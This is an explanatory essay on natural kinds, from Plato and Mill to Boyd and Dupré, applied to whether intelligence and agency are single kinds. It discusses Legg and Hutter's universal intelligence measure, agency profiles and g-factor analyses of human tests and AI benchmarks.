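# Carving nature at its joints: natural kinds and whether intelligence is one

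## Plato's image and what makes a kind natural

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world, not just the interests of the people who use it. Gold and electrons are standard examples, and tigers are a more doubtful one. Natural kinds seem to explain how people can learn about a whole class of things by studying a few of them. Philosophers disagree about which groupings qualify, including whether intelligence and agency do. The image of carving nature at its joints goes back to Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914).

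In the second half of the dialogue, Socrates looks back at the two speeches he has given, one against favouring a lover and one for it, and finds two procedures in them (265d–266b). In the first, which scholars call collection, a speaker brings scattered particulars together under one idea so that the audience knows what the speech is about. In the second, division, the speaker cuts the idea up again by classes, "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part "after the manner of a bad carver".

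Socrates' example is madness, and both speeches treated love as a form of it. He compares madness to a single body that has parts of the same name on its left and right sides. In the first speech he kept cutting on the left until he reached a "left-handed love" that deserved blame. In the second he found, on the right, the madness that comes from the gods, whose four varieties are prophecy, mystic rites, poetry and a divine love that is the source of great blessings. So the two speeches need not contradict each other, because they concern two things that share a word.

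Socrates does not explain how to tell a joint from any other place to cut. Most twentieth-century commentators took collection and division to be Plato's new method for reaching definitions. *What are collections and divisions good for?* (2020) argues instead that people use both procedures in ordinary thought and speech, and that a philosopher who wants to know what a thing is needs considerations from outside them. If that is right, the passage sets a task but leaves open how to check the result, and much of the modern writing on natural kinds is an attempt to find a way to do so.

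### Mill's sulphur and Quine's emeralds

The word "natural" is misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that it describes the grouping, not the things in it. A synthetic element that exists only in laboratories can therefore be a natural kind, but "footwear under $100" can't, because the price limit reflects a person's budget. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), prefers the term "real kinds" because the important contrast is with arbitrary groupings, not with artificial or social ones.

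John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, gave the contrast its classic form. Take the class of white things. Its members share whiteness and whatever follows from whiteness, and there the resemblance stops. Sulphur is different. Chemists had studied it for generations without exhausting what samples of it have in common, and they expected to find more. Magnus (2013), in *No Grist for Mill on Natural Kinds*, gives the example of laboratory rats: researchers learn facts about rats in general from a sample, including facts that nobody used to define a rat. Mill thought the gap between the two sorts of class was one of principle, an "unfathomable chasm" and not a ditch with a visible bottom. (He wrote of "Kinds" with a capital K; the phrase "natural kind" came from later writers.)

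Mill said less about why the shared properties occur together. He thought many of them simply coexist, with no causal law connecting them. Two early critics, Franklin and Franklin, objected in 1888 that so much agreement could not be coincidence and must come from a law of causation or a common origin. Most later theorists have agreed with the critics.

In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine used kinds to address a puzzle about induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. His colleague Nelson Goodman had invented the predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. The puzzle is to explain why nobody believes this. Quine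 answered that two green emeralds are of a kind, while a green one and a blue one are not, and that induction depends on such similarity.

Quine argued that the human sense of similarity matches the world to some extent because natural selection would have favoured creatures whose groupings led to good predictions. He knew this explanation had limits. People feel strongly that things of one colour are alike, but science finds little else that they share. Quine expected each mature science to replace the general notion of similarity with something more exact. A zoologist, for instance, can ask how recently two animals had a common ancestor.

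### The usual criteria, and three cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists the criteria philosophers most often propose. Members of a kind should have properties in common, and the kind should support induction and figure in laws of nature. Kinds should have sharp boundaries and form a hierarchy, so that two of them overlap only where one contains the other. A further requirement is that the members actually "form a kind", which mostly amounts to admitting that shared properties, inductions and laws are not enough to define one.

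Chlorine is a very good example of a natural kind. Every chlorine atom has seventeen protons, every argon atom has eighteen, and no nucleus can have a number in between. The charge of the nucleus explains the arrangement of the electrons, which explains how chlorine reacts, so a chemist who has tested one sample can predict how the next will behave. But even in chemistry, categories don't always meet the requirement that kinds form a hierarchy, in which one of any two overlapping kinds contains the other. Isotopes nest inside their element, but tin has a metallic form and a non-metallic one, so "tin" and "metal" overlap and neither contains the other. Either metals are not a kind or the hierarchy requirement is too strict.

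Jade is not a single natural kind, even though the word is old and the trade in jade has flourished. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike but differ in composition. Someone who analysed a hundred pieces of jadeite would have no grounds for expecting the same result from a piece of nephrite.

It is hard to say what makes a biological species a natural kind. No gene sequence occurs in every member of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* and in nothing else. Species also change gradually, so they have no sharp boundaries in time. Intrinsic likeness is not enough for membership either, since a cat-like animal that evolved on a distant planet would not be a cat. Biologists disagree about what a species is. One definition is a population whose members interbreed, and another is a line of common descent. Organisms that reproduce asexually can form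 species only under the second definition. Induction still works for species, because a geneticist who studies a few fruit flies learns a great deal about the rest.

Some philosophers and biologists conclude that a species is a single scattered individual, with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind. Others conclude that the criteria suit chemistry but are too strict for everything else.

### Four accounts

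Essentialists keep the strict criteria and accept the consequences. They hold that every natural kind has a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for membership, and many add that these properties are intrinsic and microscopic. Electrons fit this view exactly, because something is an electron if and only if it has a certain mass, charge and spin. The chemical elements fit too, and an element's atomic number also explains most of its other properties, which is a very good account of why inferences about the element are reliable.

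Khalidi points out that essentialism suits particles, elements and compounds but excludes most of the categories that scientists use. Some essentialists accept this and deny that species are kinds. Others make descent the essence of a species and give up the claim that essences are intrinsic. Khalidi adds that a list of essential properties does not explain why those properties occur together. For chlorine, the explanation comes from physics.

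Part of essentialism's modern appeal comes from an argument about words. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the liquid in its lakes and rain has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Still, Putnam argued, "water" on Earth already meant H2O, because the word applied to whatever was the same liquid as the samples people pointed to, and scientists had to discover what made it the same. A word can therefore pick out a kind long before anyone can define it. Saul Kripke made a similar argument about gold and tigers.

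This argument does not prove that kinds have essences. The philosopher Nathan Salmon showed that it needs a further premise, that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and this premise is already essentialist. Putnam later moved away from Kripke's essentialism, as *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts. Pointing at samples can also fail to pick out a single kind, as it did when people learned the word "jade" from samples of two different minerals.

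Richard Boyd built his account around species. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No single property has to be present in every member. Within a species, interbreeding spreads the same genes through the population, and a shared habitat weeds out many departures from the norm. Where an animal depends on camouflage, for example, individuals of the wrong colour tend to get eaten. Boyd can therefore allow exceptions and vague boundaries and still explain why inferences from one member to another usually succeed. This account fits biology best, and it directly answers the old objection to Mill.

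Boyd's account has trouble with the mechanism that is supposed to hold a kind's properties together. An electron has no known inner workings that keep its charge and mass together, and Boyd came to agree that not all natural kinds are clusters of this sort. Other categories have too many mechanisms. Chromosomes determine sex in humans and temperature does so in many reptiles, yet "male" and "female" look like useful categories across the animal kingdom. The philosopher Carl Craver also doubts that anyone can say, without some convention, where one mechanism stops and the next begins, or when two are of the same type.

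Matthew Slater's remedy is to drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster be stable enough for inference. Khalidi keeps causation but allows it many forms, including mechanisms. Khalidi's repair looks better, because a cluster that has been stable so far may not stay stable when conditions change, and it is hard to judge whether it will without some idea of what produces it.

John Dupré's promiscuous realism holds that the world has many real divisions, which cut across one another, and that no single classification is the correct one. People choose among classifications according to what they want to know. Gardeners use the name "lily" for callas and cannas, though botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*. An ecologist may group fungi, worms and some bacteria together because they all consume decomposing matter, while a biologist interested in ancestry puts them far apart.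 Both groupings reflect real features of the organisms, and each supports inferences that the other does not. Plato's image of the butcher can also illustrate this. Khalidi prints American and British diagrams of beef cuts side by side, and they divide the same animal differently, though neither seems to get the anatomy wrong.

Liberal accounts of natural kinds risk allowing an endless number of them. Elements whose English names begin with "b" share that property, but nobody wants to count them as a kind. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that such accounts end up amounting to conventionalism. Khalidi replies that there are so many joints that people may have to choose which to use, even though they didn't make them. That reply seems right, but we still have to show that each proposed grouping supports some inference beyond its own definition.

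Conventionalists deny that any classification, even a scientific one, has a special status in nature. In a cautious version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with John Locke, real divisions may exist, but investigators are unlikely to have found them and mostly observe smooth gradation. The sociologist Steve Woolgar went further, claiming that "there is no object beyond discourse". Conventionalists can find real support in the history of science. Chemists before Lavoisier thought phlogisticated air was a kind, and physicians once thought the same of hysteria. Researchers in many fields could also move a boundary slightly without losing anything.

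Realists point in reply to the success of categories like those of chemistry, which let chemists predict reactions and make new materials. That success would be strange luck if the categories corresponded to nothing. Agreement between cultures is weaker evidence. In *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, Slater and Borghini quote a biologist who was struck that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised the same species as Western scientists. But both groups have human eyes and brains, which might explain the match.

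Showing that people invented a category also settles little, because an invented category may or may not have real instances. Ian Hacking's example is child abuse, a category that paediatricians in Denver introduced in 1961 and that later investigators applied to real cases. By contrast, a British inquiry into reports of satanic ritual abuse found that the evidence did not substantiate any of the charges.

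Bold conventionalism is the hardest of the four to defend. The choice among the others seems to depend on the science, with essences suiting elements and clusters suiting species. Hacking took this lack of a single theory as a reason to stop talking about natural kinds altogether. A milder conclusion is that we can examine a particular candidate without first deciding which theory is true of all natural kinds.

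### Kinds and quantities

A kind, such as gold, differs from a quantity, such as mass. A ring is either gold or not, and if it is, we can infer many of its other properties. For instance, the metal will dissolve in mercury at room temperature, and most acids will not affect it. Mass comes in amounts, and things with the same mass can be very different. Khalidi mentions a laptop and a pineapple that each have a mass of one kilogram, and they have nothing in particular in common beyond what follows from that mass.

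Mass is nonetheless as real as anything in physics. Newton's law of gravitation relates masses and distances without reference to kinds. Even the law that planets travel in ellipses, which sounds like a law about a kind, holds because planets have mass and has little to do with their being planets. Quine blurred this distinction between properties and kinds when he counted positively charged things as a kind. An up quark, a uranium nucleus and a balloon rubbed on a jumper may all carry positive charge, and the laws of charge apply to all of them, but it is a stretch to call them one kind. A real property supports the inference in such a case, but the things that share it need not form a kind.

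The line between quantities and kinds is not perfectly sharp. Khalidi allows that "massive object" might be a kind, since all such objects attract one another, even though "object of one kilogram" is not. Height is a simpler case. It is objective, anyone with a tape can measure it, and tailors and doctors rely on it. But people vary in height continuously, with no gap between the short and the tall, and sharing a height of 180 centimetres does not put a person and a bookcase in the same kind. Measurements that repeat well and predict other things are good evidence for a quantity, but it takes further evidence to show that the things at one end of the scale are a kind.

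The first of three questions to ask about any candidate for a natural kind is whether its properties occur together more often than they would by chance, beyond what the definition already guarantees. White things fail this test.

One test of a natural kind is whether a single mechanism explains why its properties occur together. Jade fails this test because two different minerals produce the same look. Failing doesn't always rule out a natural kind, as the case of male and female animals suggests, but it is a warning that the properties may not always occur together.

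To test whether inferences carry over to new cases, researchers can take something that was not used to form the category, establish that it has some of the properties, and check whether it has the others. Chlorine from an unfamiliar source passes this test every time. A pattern that researchers have found in a single population may hold only there, and they cannot find out whether it does by collecting more data from that population.

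## Whether intelligence and agency are each one thing

Intelligence is a harder case than chlorine or jade, because researchers don't agree on what they would be sampling. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions. Intelligence realists think that one computational process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists think that the word covers many capacities, each of which makes sense only for a certain kind of creature in certain surroundings. Many researchers hold views in between. For example, someone might believe in a universal process but test one skill at a time because nobody has a usable test of the whole.

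### One scale for every agent

Realism has its best case in a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and wrote it as a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is anything that takes in the history so far and chooses an action, such as a computer program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given what has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

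$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $\Sigma$ means adding up the results over all these environments, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's final score.

That leaves the weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, known as the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop will print it, while no short program will print a long random string. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of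 about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

They favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. One fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

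The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. A program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards will generally beat one that acts at random. A program that also remembers the previous step will do better, and one that looks two steps ahead will do better still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the simple table-based program because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns in any other. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't serve as a practical test.

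This is a good case for realism because it doesn't take human beings as the standard and it suggests why one ability might help almost everywhere. Simple environments tend to have regularities, and an agent that learns from regularities has an advantage in all of them. But the formula places no limits on what goes on inside the agent, so a high score doesn't reveal any particular process. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used a version in which later rewards count for less, and proved that an agent could come as close as you like to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's early moves in a stored table. Even if the measure works perfectly, it gives a quantity, like mass, and realists would still have to show that the high scorers share a mechanism.

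### The choice of weights

The usual objection to the formula concerns the weights. Suppose there are only two environments and two agents:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

A is the more intelligent with equal weights and B is with the other weights, though neither agent has changed. A wins whenever the first environment has more than three-sevenths of the total weight, and B wins whenever it has less. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, a one-bit difference in program length would be enough to reverse the ranking. A wins if the two environments have programs of equal length, but if the first needs one bit more than the second, its share falls to a third and B wins.

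Program lengths depend on the reference machine, since a task that takes a long program in one computer language may take a single command in another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

Hutter's later work with Leike shows that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine if we don't restrict it. Suppose AIXI is defined for one reference machine, and an environment responds to its first action with zero reward forever and to any other first action with the maximum reward forever. We can design a second reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to zero, and any agent with a different first action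 scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some machine gives it almost the highest score available. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter themselves say that these machines are contrived. A defender of the measure could rule them out, but would need a good account of which machines are natural, and nobody has one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects a more basic assumption, the appeal to Occam's razor, though it endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions. The weights are therefore a choice. Some choices are silly, such as the one that makes doing nothing the most intelligent behavior, but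 it is hard to see how mathematics alone could pick out the right one.

Weights aren't needed when one agent dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent C that scored 0.95 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second would beat both A and B in each, so it would win under any positive weights.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over the whole set of computable environments. If two agents behave differently, their actions diverge at some point, and there is always an environment that rewards the first agent forever from that point and gives the second nothing, and another that does the reverse. So to use dominance we have to choose which environments we care about, but that choice is much easier to defend than a precise set of weights. For example, an employer who lists fifty tasks may not know how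 to weight them but can still see that one candidate is better at all fifty.

### Strange intelligence and desert ants

The pluralist case starts from almost the same definition as Legg and Hutter's. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They disagree with Legg and Hutter about adding up performance across that range, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and, in their view, no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

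Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar if it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A strange intelligence may be far better than people in one area and far worse in another, and it may make errors that hardly any person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have used errors like this to argue that image classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning counts against AI enthusiasts, because a language model's high IQ score shows that it can do IQ tests but may not predict what the same score would predict in a person.

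Much of this seems right, but it doesn't rule out every ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". If all the plausible weightings agree on a ranking, the choice between them doesn't matter. They also expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, but this forecast doesn't follow from the lack of natural weights. An AI system could overtake people on every task on a long list even if nobody found the correct way to weight the tasks.

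Oldenburg and her co-authors use the desert ant to make a different argument for pluralism. The ant lives in terrain with few features and finds its way home by path integration, tracking how far and in what direction it has travelled and working out the way back. This method would do badly in a forest full of obstacles, where steering by landmarks would work much better. Each method is best in its own environment, so either there is no universal best or the best depends on context.

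A realist can reply that ants and people face the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and solve it by different means. Pluralists answer that the ant has no such problem, and that "path planning" is a description imposed by an outside observer. This answer goes too far, because the ant does have to get home, and treating its behaviour as a solution to that problem helps a biologist predict where it will fail. The example still counts against the idea that a single strategy is best everywhere, but not against Legg and Hutter's measure, on which an agent that could learn either method as the terrain required would score higher.

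Another problem for pluralism is that if we judge each creature only by how well it copes in its own niche, every surviving species is intelligent, including bacteria and beetles, and the word no longer distinguishes between them. Oldenburg and colleagues raise this objection and accept much of it. They suggest that a pluralist might do better to ask about other properties, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others. The objection is weaker against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because their definition requires the use of information and allows for degrees of breadth. On their definition, a beetle can be a little intelligent without being as broadly intelligent as a crow. But a pluralist who says this accepts some comparisons between species, which is closer to moderate realism.

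### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that evolution has specialised people, though they think of themselves as general and can't see what they are unable to do. His example is chess, which he says humans play badly because they don't have the memory to search through many lines of play, so computers easily beat them.

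Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. As for chess, he thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

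Hassabis's argument about chess is stronger than his argument about Turing machines. A cheap laptop with unlimited storage could also run any program, including any learning program, so being a Turing machine in principle doesn't set brains apart from much less intelligent machines. The range of things people have learned to do, from mathematics to building aircraft, is better evidence that human intelligence is broad.

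LeCun then joined a proposal to drop the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that a definition of the field's goal should be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular ones each fail somewhere. Matching a well-educated adult is not really general, they argue, because adults aren't. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, would need an ever-growing set of tests. Legg and Hutter's asks for strong performance in more environments than any finite system could manage. (This last charge is a little unfair. The formula gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to do well everywhere.)

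Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The measure is how fast it learns. The first half of this definition needs no weights because the system must be able to exceed humans at every human task. The second half does need something like weights, since somebody has to decide which other tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined utility precisely and leave the matter to others, so their definition has the same difficulty that Legg and Hutter had with their weights.

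Much of this dispute is verbal. Both sides accept that computers beat the best human chess players, that people can learn many different things, and that no finite system can learn everything quickly. They disagree about whether to call the human range "general". LeCun had earlier made the same complaint about the word in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, calling AGI "kind of a misnomer". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the words used to name a field's goal matter, because a field that takes humans as its model may aim too low. That may well be true, but it is a reason to choose a different goal and has no bearing on whether general intelligence exists.

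Other parts of the dispute are factual. Researchers can measure how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task, and whether a specialist outperforms a generalist built with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues think the specialist does, and doubt that the same AI should predict how proteins fold and also fold laundry. They allow that a general system might catch up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, and then it may be hard to say whether the specialist or the generalist has won. Whether skills are correlated, in people or in AI models, is also a factual question, and it matters most for deciding whether a single capacity underlies them.

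### Agency as a kind and as a profile

The same question is slightly easier to answer for agency, because there are fewer candidates for what agency might consist of. Philosophers have traditionally understood an agent as something that acts intentionally, for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action also seem able to exhibit agency, and recent accounts try to cover these simpler cases, along with AI.

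In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) argues that agency is one thing. Members of a functional kind, such as clocks, share what they do but may be made of completely different things. On this account, the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of its actions, which represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. Davoody Beni calls this property "super-explanatory", and it is meant to explain an agent's other properties as atomic number explains chlorine's. It might do so because a system that can work out the results of actions it hasn't taken can choose between them, find another route when the first one fails, and cope with situations it has never met.

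Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* divides agency into five dimensions. Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek certain states and maintain them when something interferes. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. Planning covers long-term plans and a learned sense that one outcome is useful for reaching another. Intentionality is acting for reasons and, at its fullest, being able to reflect on those reasons and revise them.

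A system needs at least a little goal-directedness to be an agent. Apart from that requirement, the definitions of the dimensions allow a system to be high on one and low on another. Dung can still say that one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on all five dimensions and higher on some. This is dominance again, and as before it leaves many pairs unranked.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. For Dung, a highly goal-directed system represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then picks the best action. This is nearly the same as the property Davoody Beni considers essential to agency. But Davoody Beni requires that property for a system to count as an agent at all, while Dung places it at the high end of one of five scales.

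A basic thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It doesn't represent what would happen if it left the heating off, so on the functional-kind view it is not an agent. A controller that forecasts how fast the house will cool and chooses when to start the boiler might be. On Dung's view, the thermostat arguably has a little goal-directedness, since it keeps the temperature steady despite disturbances, and a little efficacy, since it warms the room without help, but it doesn't learn, plan or act for reasons.

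Bacteria avoid harmful substances, and Dung counts them as minimally goal-directed, autonomous and efficacious, like all living things, but doesn't credit them with planning or intentionality. Whether a bacterium models the outcomes of its actions depends on what counts as a model. If a chemical reaction that usually steers the cell away from danger is enough, bacteria are agents, but then it is difficult to exclude thermostats. If a model has to represent actions that the bacterium doesn't take, bacteria are probably not agents.

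A company considering a price increase usually estimates how its customers would respond. That is a counterfactual model of an outcome, if its staff's forecasts count as its own. Dung's efficacy dimension raises the same problem. A company can do nothing without people, so it has no efficacy if they are outside helpers and a great deal if they are parts of it. It seems better to treat them as parts, as we treat a hand as part of a person. A well-run company then scores high on planning, and it has some claim to intentionality because its board can state its reasons, argue about them and change its mind.

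In Dung's analysis, a language model on its own lacks autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it, and lacks efficacy because it only produces text. To run it as an agent, developers put it inside a program that carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results and lets it continue. The model can then work through many steps after a single instruction, and it can edit files or send messages. The program raises the model's autonomy and efficacy without changing the model itself, so at least these two parts of agency belong to the model and program together. A chatbot waiting for a prompt is behind the thermostat in one respect, because the thermostat can change something in the room without being asked each time. But the chatbot is far ahead in reasoning, so neither is ahead in every respect.

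It is less clear whether the AI agent satisfies Davoody Beni's definition. It can write that deleting a file would break a program, which is a prediction about an action it hasn't taken, but such predictions may not guide what it does next. Psychologists test whether expected outcomes guide animals' actions with outcome devaluation experiments. After an animal has learned how to get a reward, they make the reward less attractive and see whether the animal stops trying to get it before it can learn from experience that the action now has a less attractive result. If it stops, it was acting to get the outcome, and if it carries on, it was probably acting from habit. Researchers could adapt this test by changing what an AI agent has reason to expect from an action and seeing whether its choice changes.

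Even a clear positive result would not show that modelling outcomes explains the rest of agency. When a model predicts outcomes very well, its developers can still choose whether to give it tools, memory or permission to act without asking. These abilities usually occur together in animals, because an animal that could foresee danger but not move would soon die. Since developers can separate them in AI systems, Dung's profile describes such systems better than a single yes-or-no answer about whether they are agents.

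## What the test scores of people and AI models show

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many populations and with many kinds of tests. Few of them doubt it, but they disagree about what causes it.

Spearman summarised the pattern with a single general factor, g. To extract it, a researcher gives several tests to a large group, puts the scores on a common scale and works out how strongly each pair of tests correlates. The simplest method then finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for more of the variation between people than any other. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, its share of the variation is

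$$\frac{1 + (10 - 1)\times 0.4}{10} = 0.46$$

With ten unrelated tests the share would still be 10%, so every set of tests has a first component of some size. For human tests the usual figure is 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Roughly half of the variation between people is therefore peculiar to particular tests or types of test. (Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, also sets aside the part of each score that no other test shares.)

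Spearman thought of g as a sort of mental energy. Later psychologists have suggested that it is processing speed, neural efficiency or a particular brain network. On all these views g is a common cause. Some people have more of it, and it raises their scores on everything. Krakauer calls this "psychological g" to distinguish it from the statistical summary, "psychometric g", which most critics accept.

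### Correlation without a common cause

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, and a test score is the sum of how well 50 of them work. Two tests that share 25 processes will then correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. If ten tests each use a random half of the processes, each pair will share about 25, and the first component will account for about 55% of the variation, well within the range for real tests. Yet probably no process is used in all ten. A single ability that supplied half the variation in every test would produce almost the same table of correlations, so we can't tell from the table which account is true.

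Two newer theories also don't assume a common cause. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities that start out separate help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches more words. Process overlap theory, from 2016, is closer to Thomson's. Different tests draw on many of the same processes, especially those that control attention and hold information in mind, and a weakness in one of these can lower scores on tests with very different content.

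The theories differ about what would happen if somebody improved one ability and left the rest alone. On Thomson's account, only tests that use the improved process should benefit. On mutualism, the benefit should spread slowly to other abilities. Raising Spearman's g should lift every score at once. Such experiments are hard to do cleanly on people.

### Serpico's case against a kind

In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico applies theories of natural kinds to this research. He begins with behavioural genetics, which treats intelligence as a dimension, a trait like height that everybody has to some degree. A kind in Boyd's sense is a cluster of properties, and g is only one property, which could at most belong to such a cluster. Serpico compares g to low mood, which helps psychiatrists diagnose depression but isn't itself a candidate for a kind. This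 seems right, though a dimension can still be a real quantity, as height is.

Geneticists usually attribute 50–80% of the variation in IQ to genetic differences, but this doesn't show that people inherit a single mechanism. This share, called heritability, describes one population in one environment. In a population where people have fewer than two arms only because of war injuries, the heritability of having two arms is zero, although genes guide the growth of arms. Phenylketonuria, a single genetic condition, can lead to a low IQ if the child eats a normal diet. But most low scores have a mixture of possible causes, such as birth complications, poor nutrition, head injuries or bad schooling, and none of these is necessary. Two people with the same IQ may also have quite different strengths.

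Serpico next makes the best case he can for intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster. On this view, the cluster consists of test performances and the mental processes behind them, and g is the mechanism that holds them together. But correlations can't show that g holds them together, and psychologists disagree about whether anything does. If nothing does, an IQ score merely adds together things that psychologists have chosen to test. Serpico thinks studying components such as working memory would be more productive. To explain why some animals escape predators faster than others, he points out, a biologist would look for genes that affect particular traits that matter for speed, not for "escape velocity" genes. He concludes that we don't need to treat intelligence as a kind at all. That conclusion depends partly on current evidence, since a well-confirmed mechanism for g would restore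 the case for a homeostatic property cluster.

Defenders of g reply that it works too well to be an invention. It predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and Krakauer cites research in which g-factors from independently designed test batteries correlated above 0.95. Those correlations are strong evidence against the view that g depends on a psychologist's choice of tests.

This evidence is a weaker answer to Thomson. If two batteries each contain twenty tests, and every test draws on a random half of the 100 processes, the two total scores will correlate at about 20/21, or 0.95, because each total draws on nearly all the processes. Such totals should also predict success at school and work. So the evidence supports g as a stable and useful quantity, but it helps much less in deciding whether one mechanism produces g.

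### One large factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks, as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 language models on twelve benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than g usually does in people. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" because the benchmarks seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

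One factor also dominates in later analyses. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

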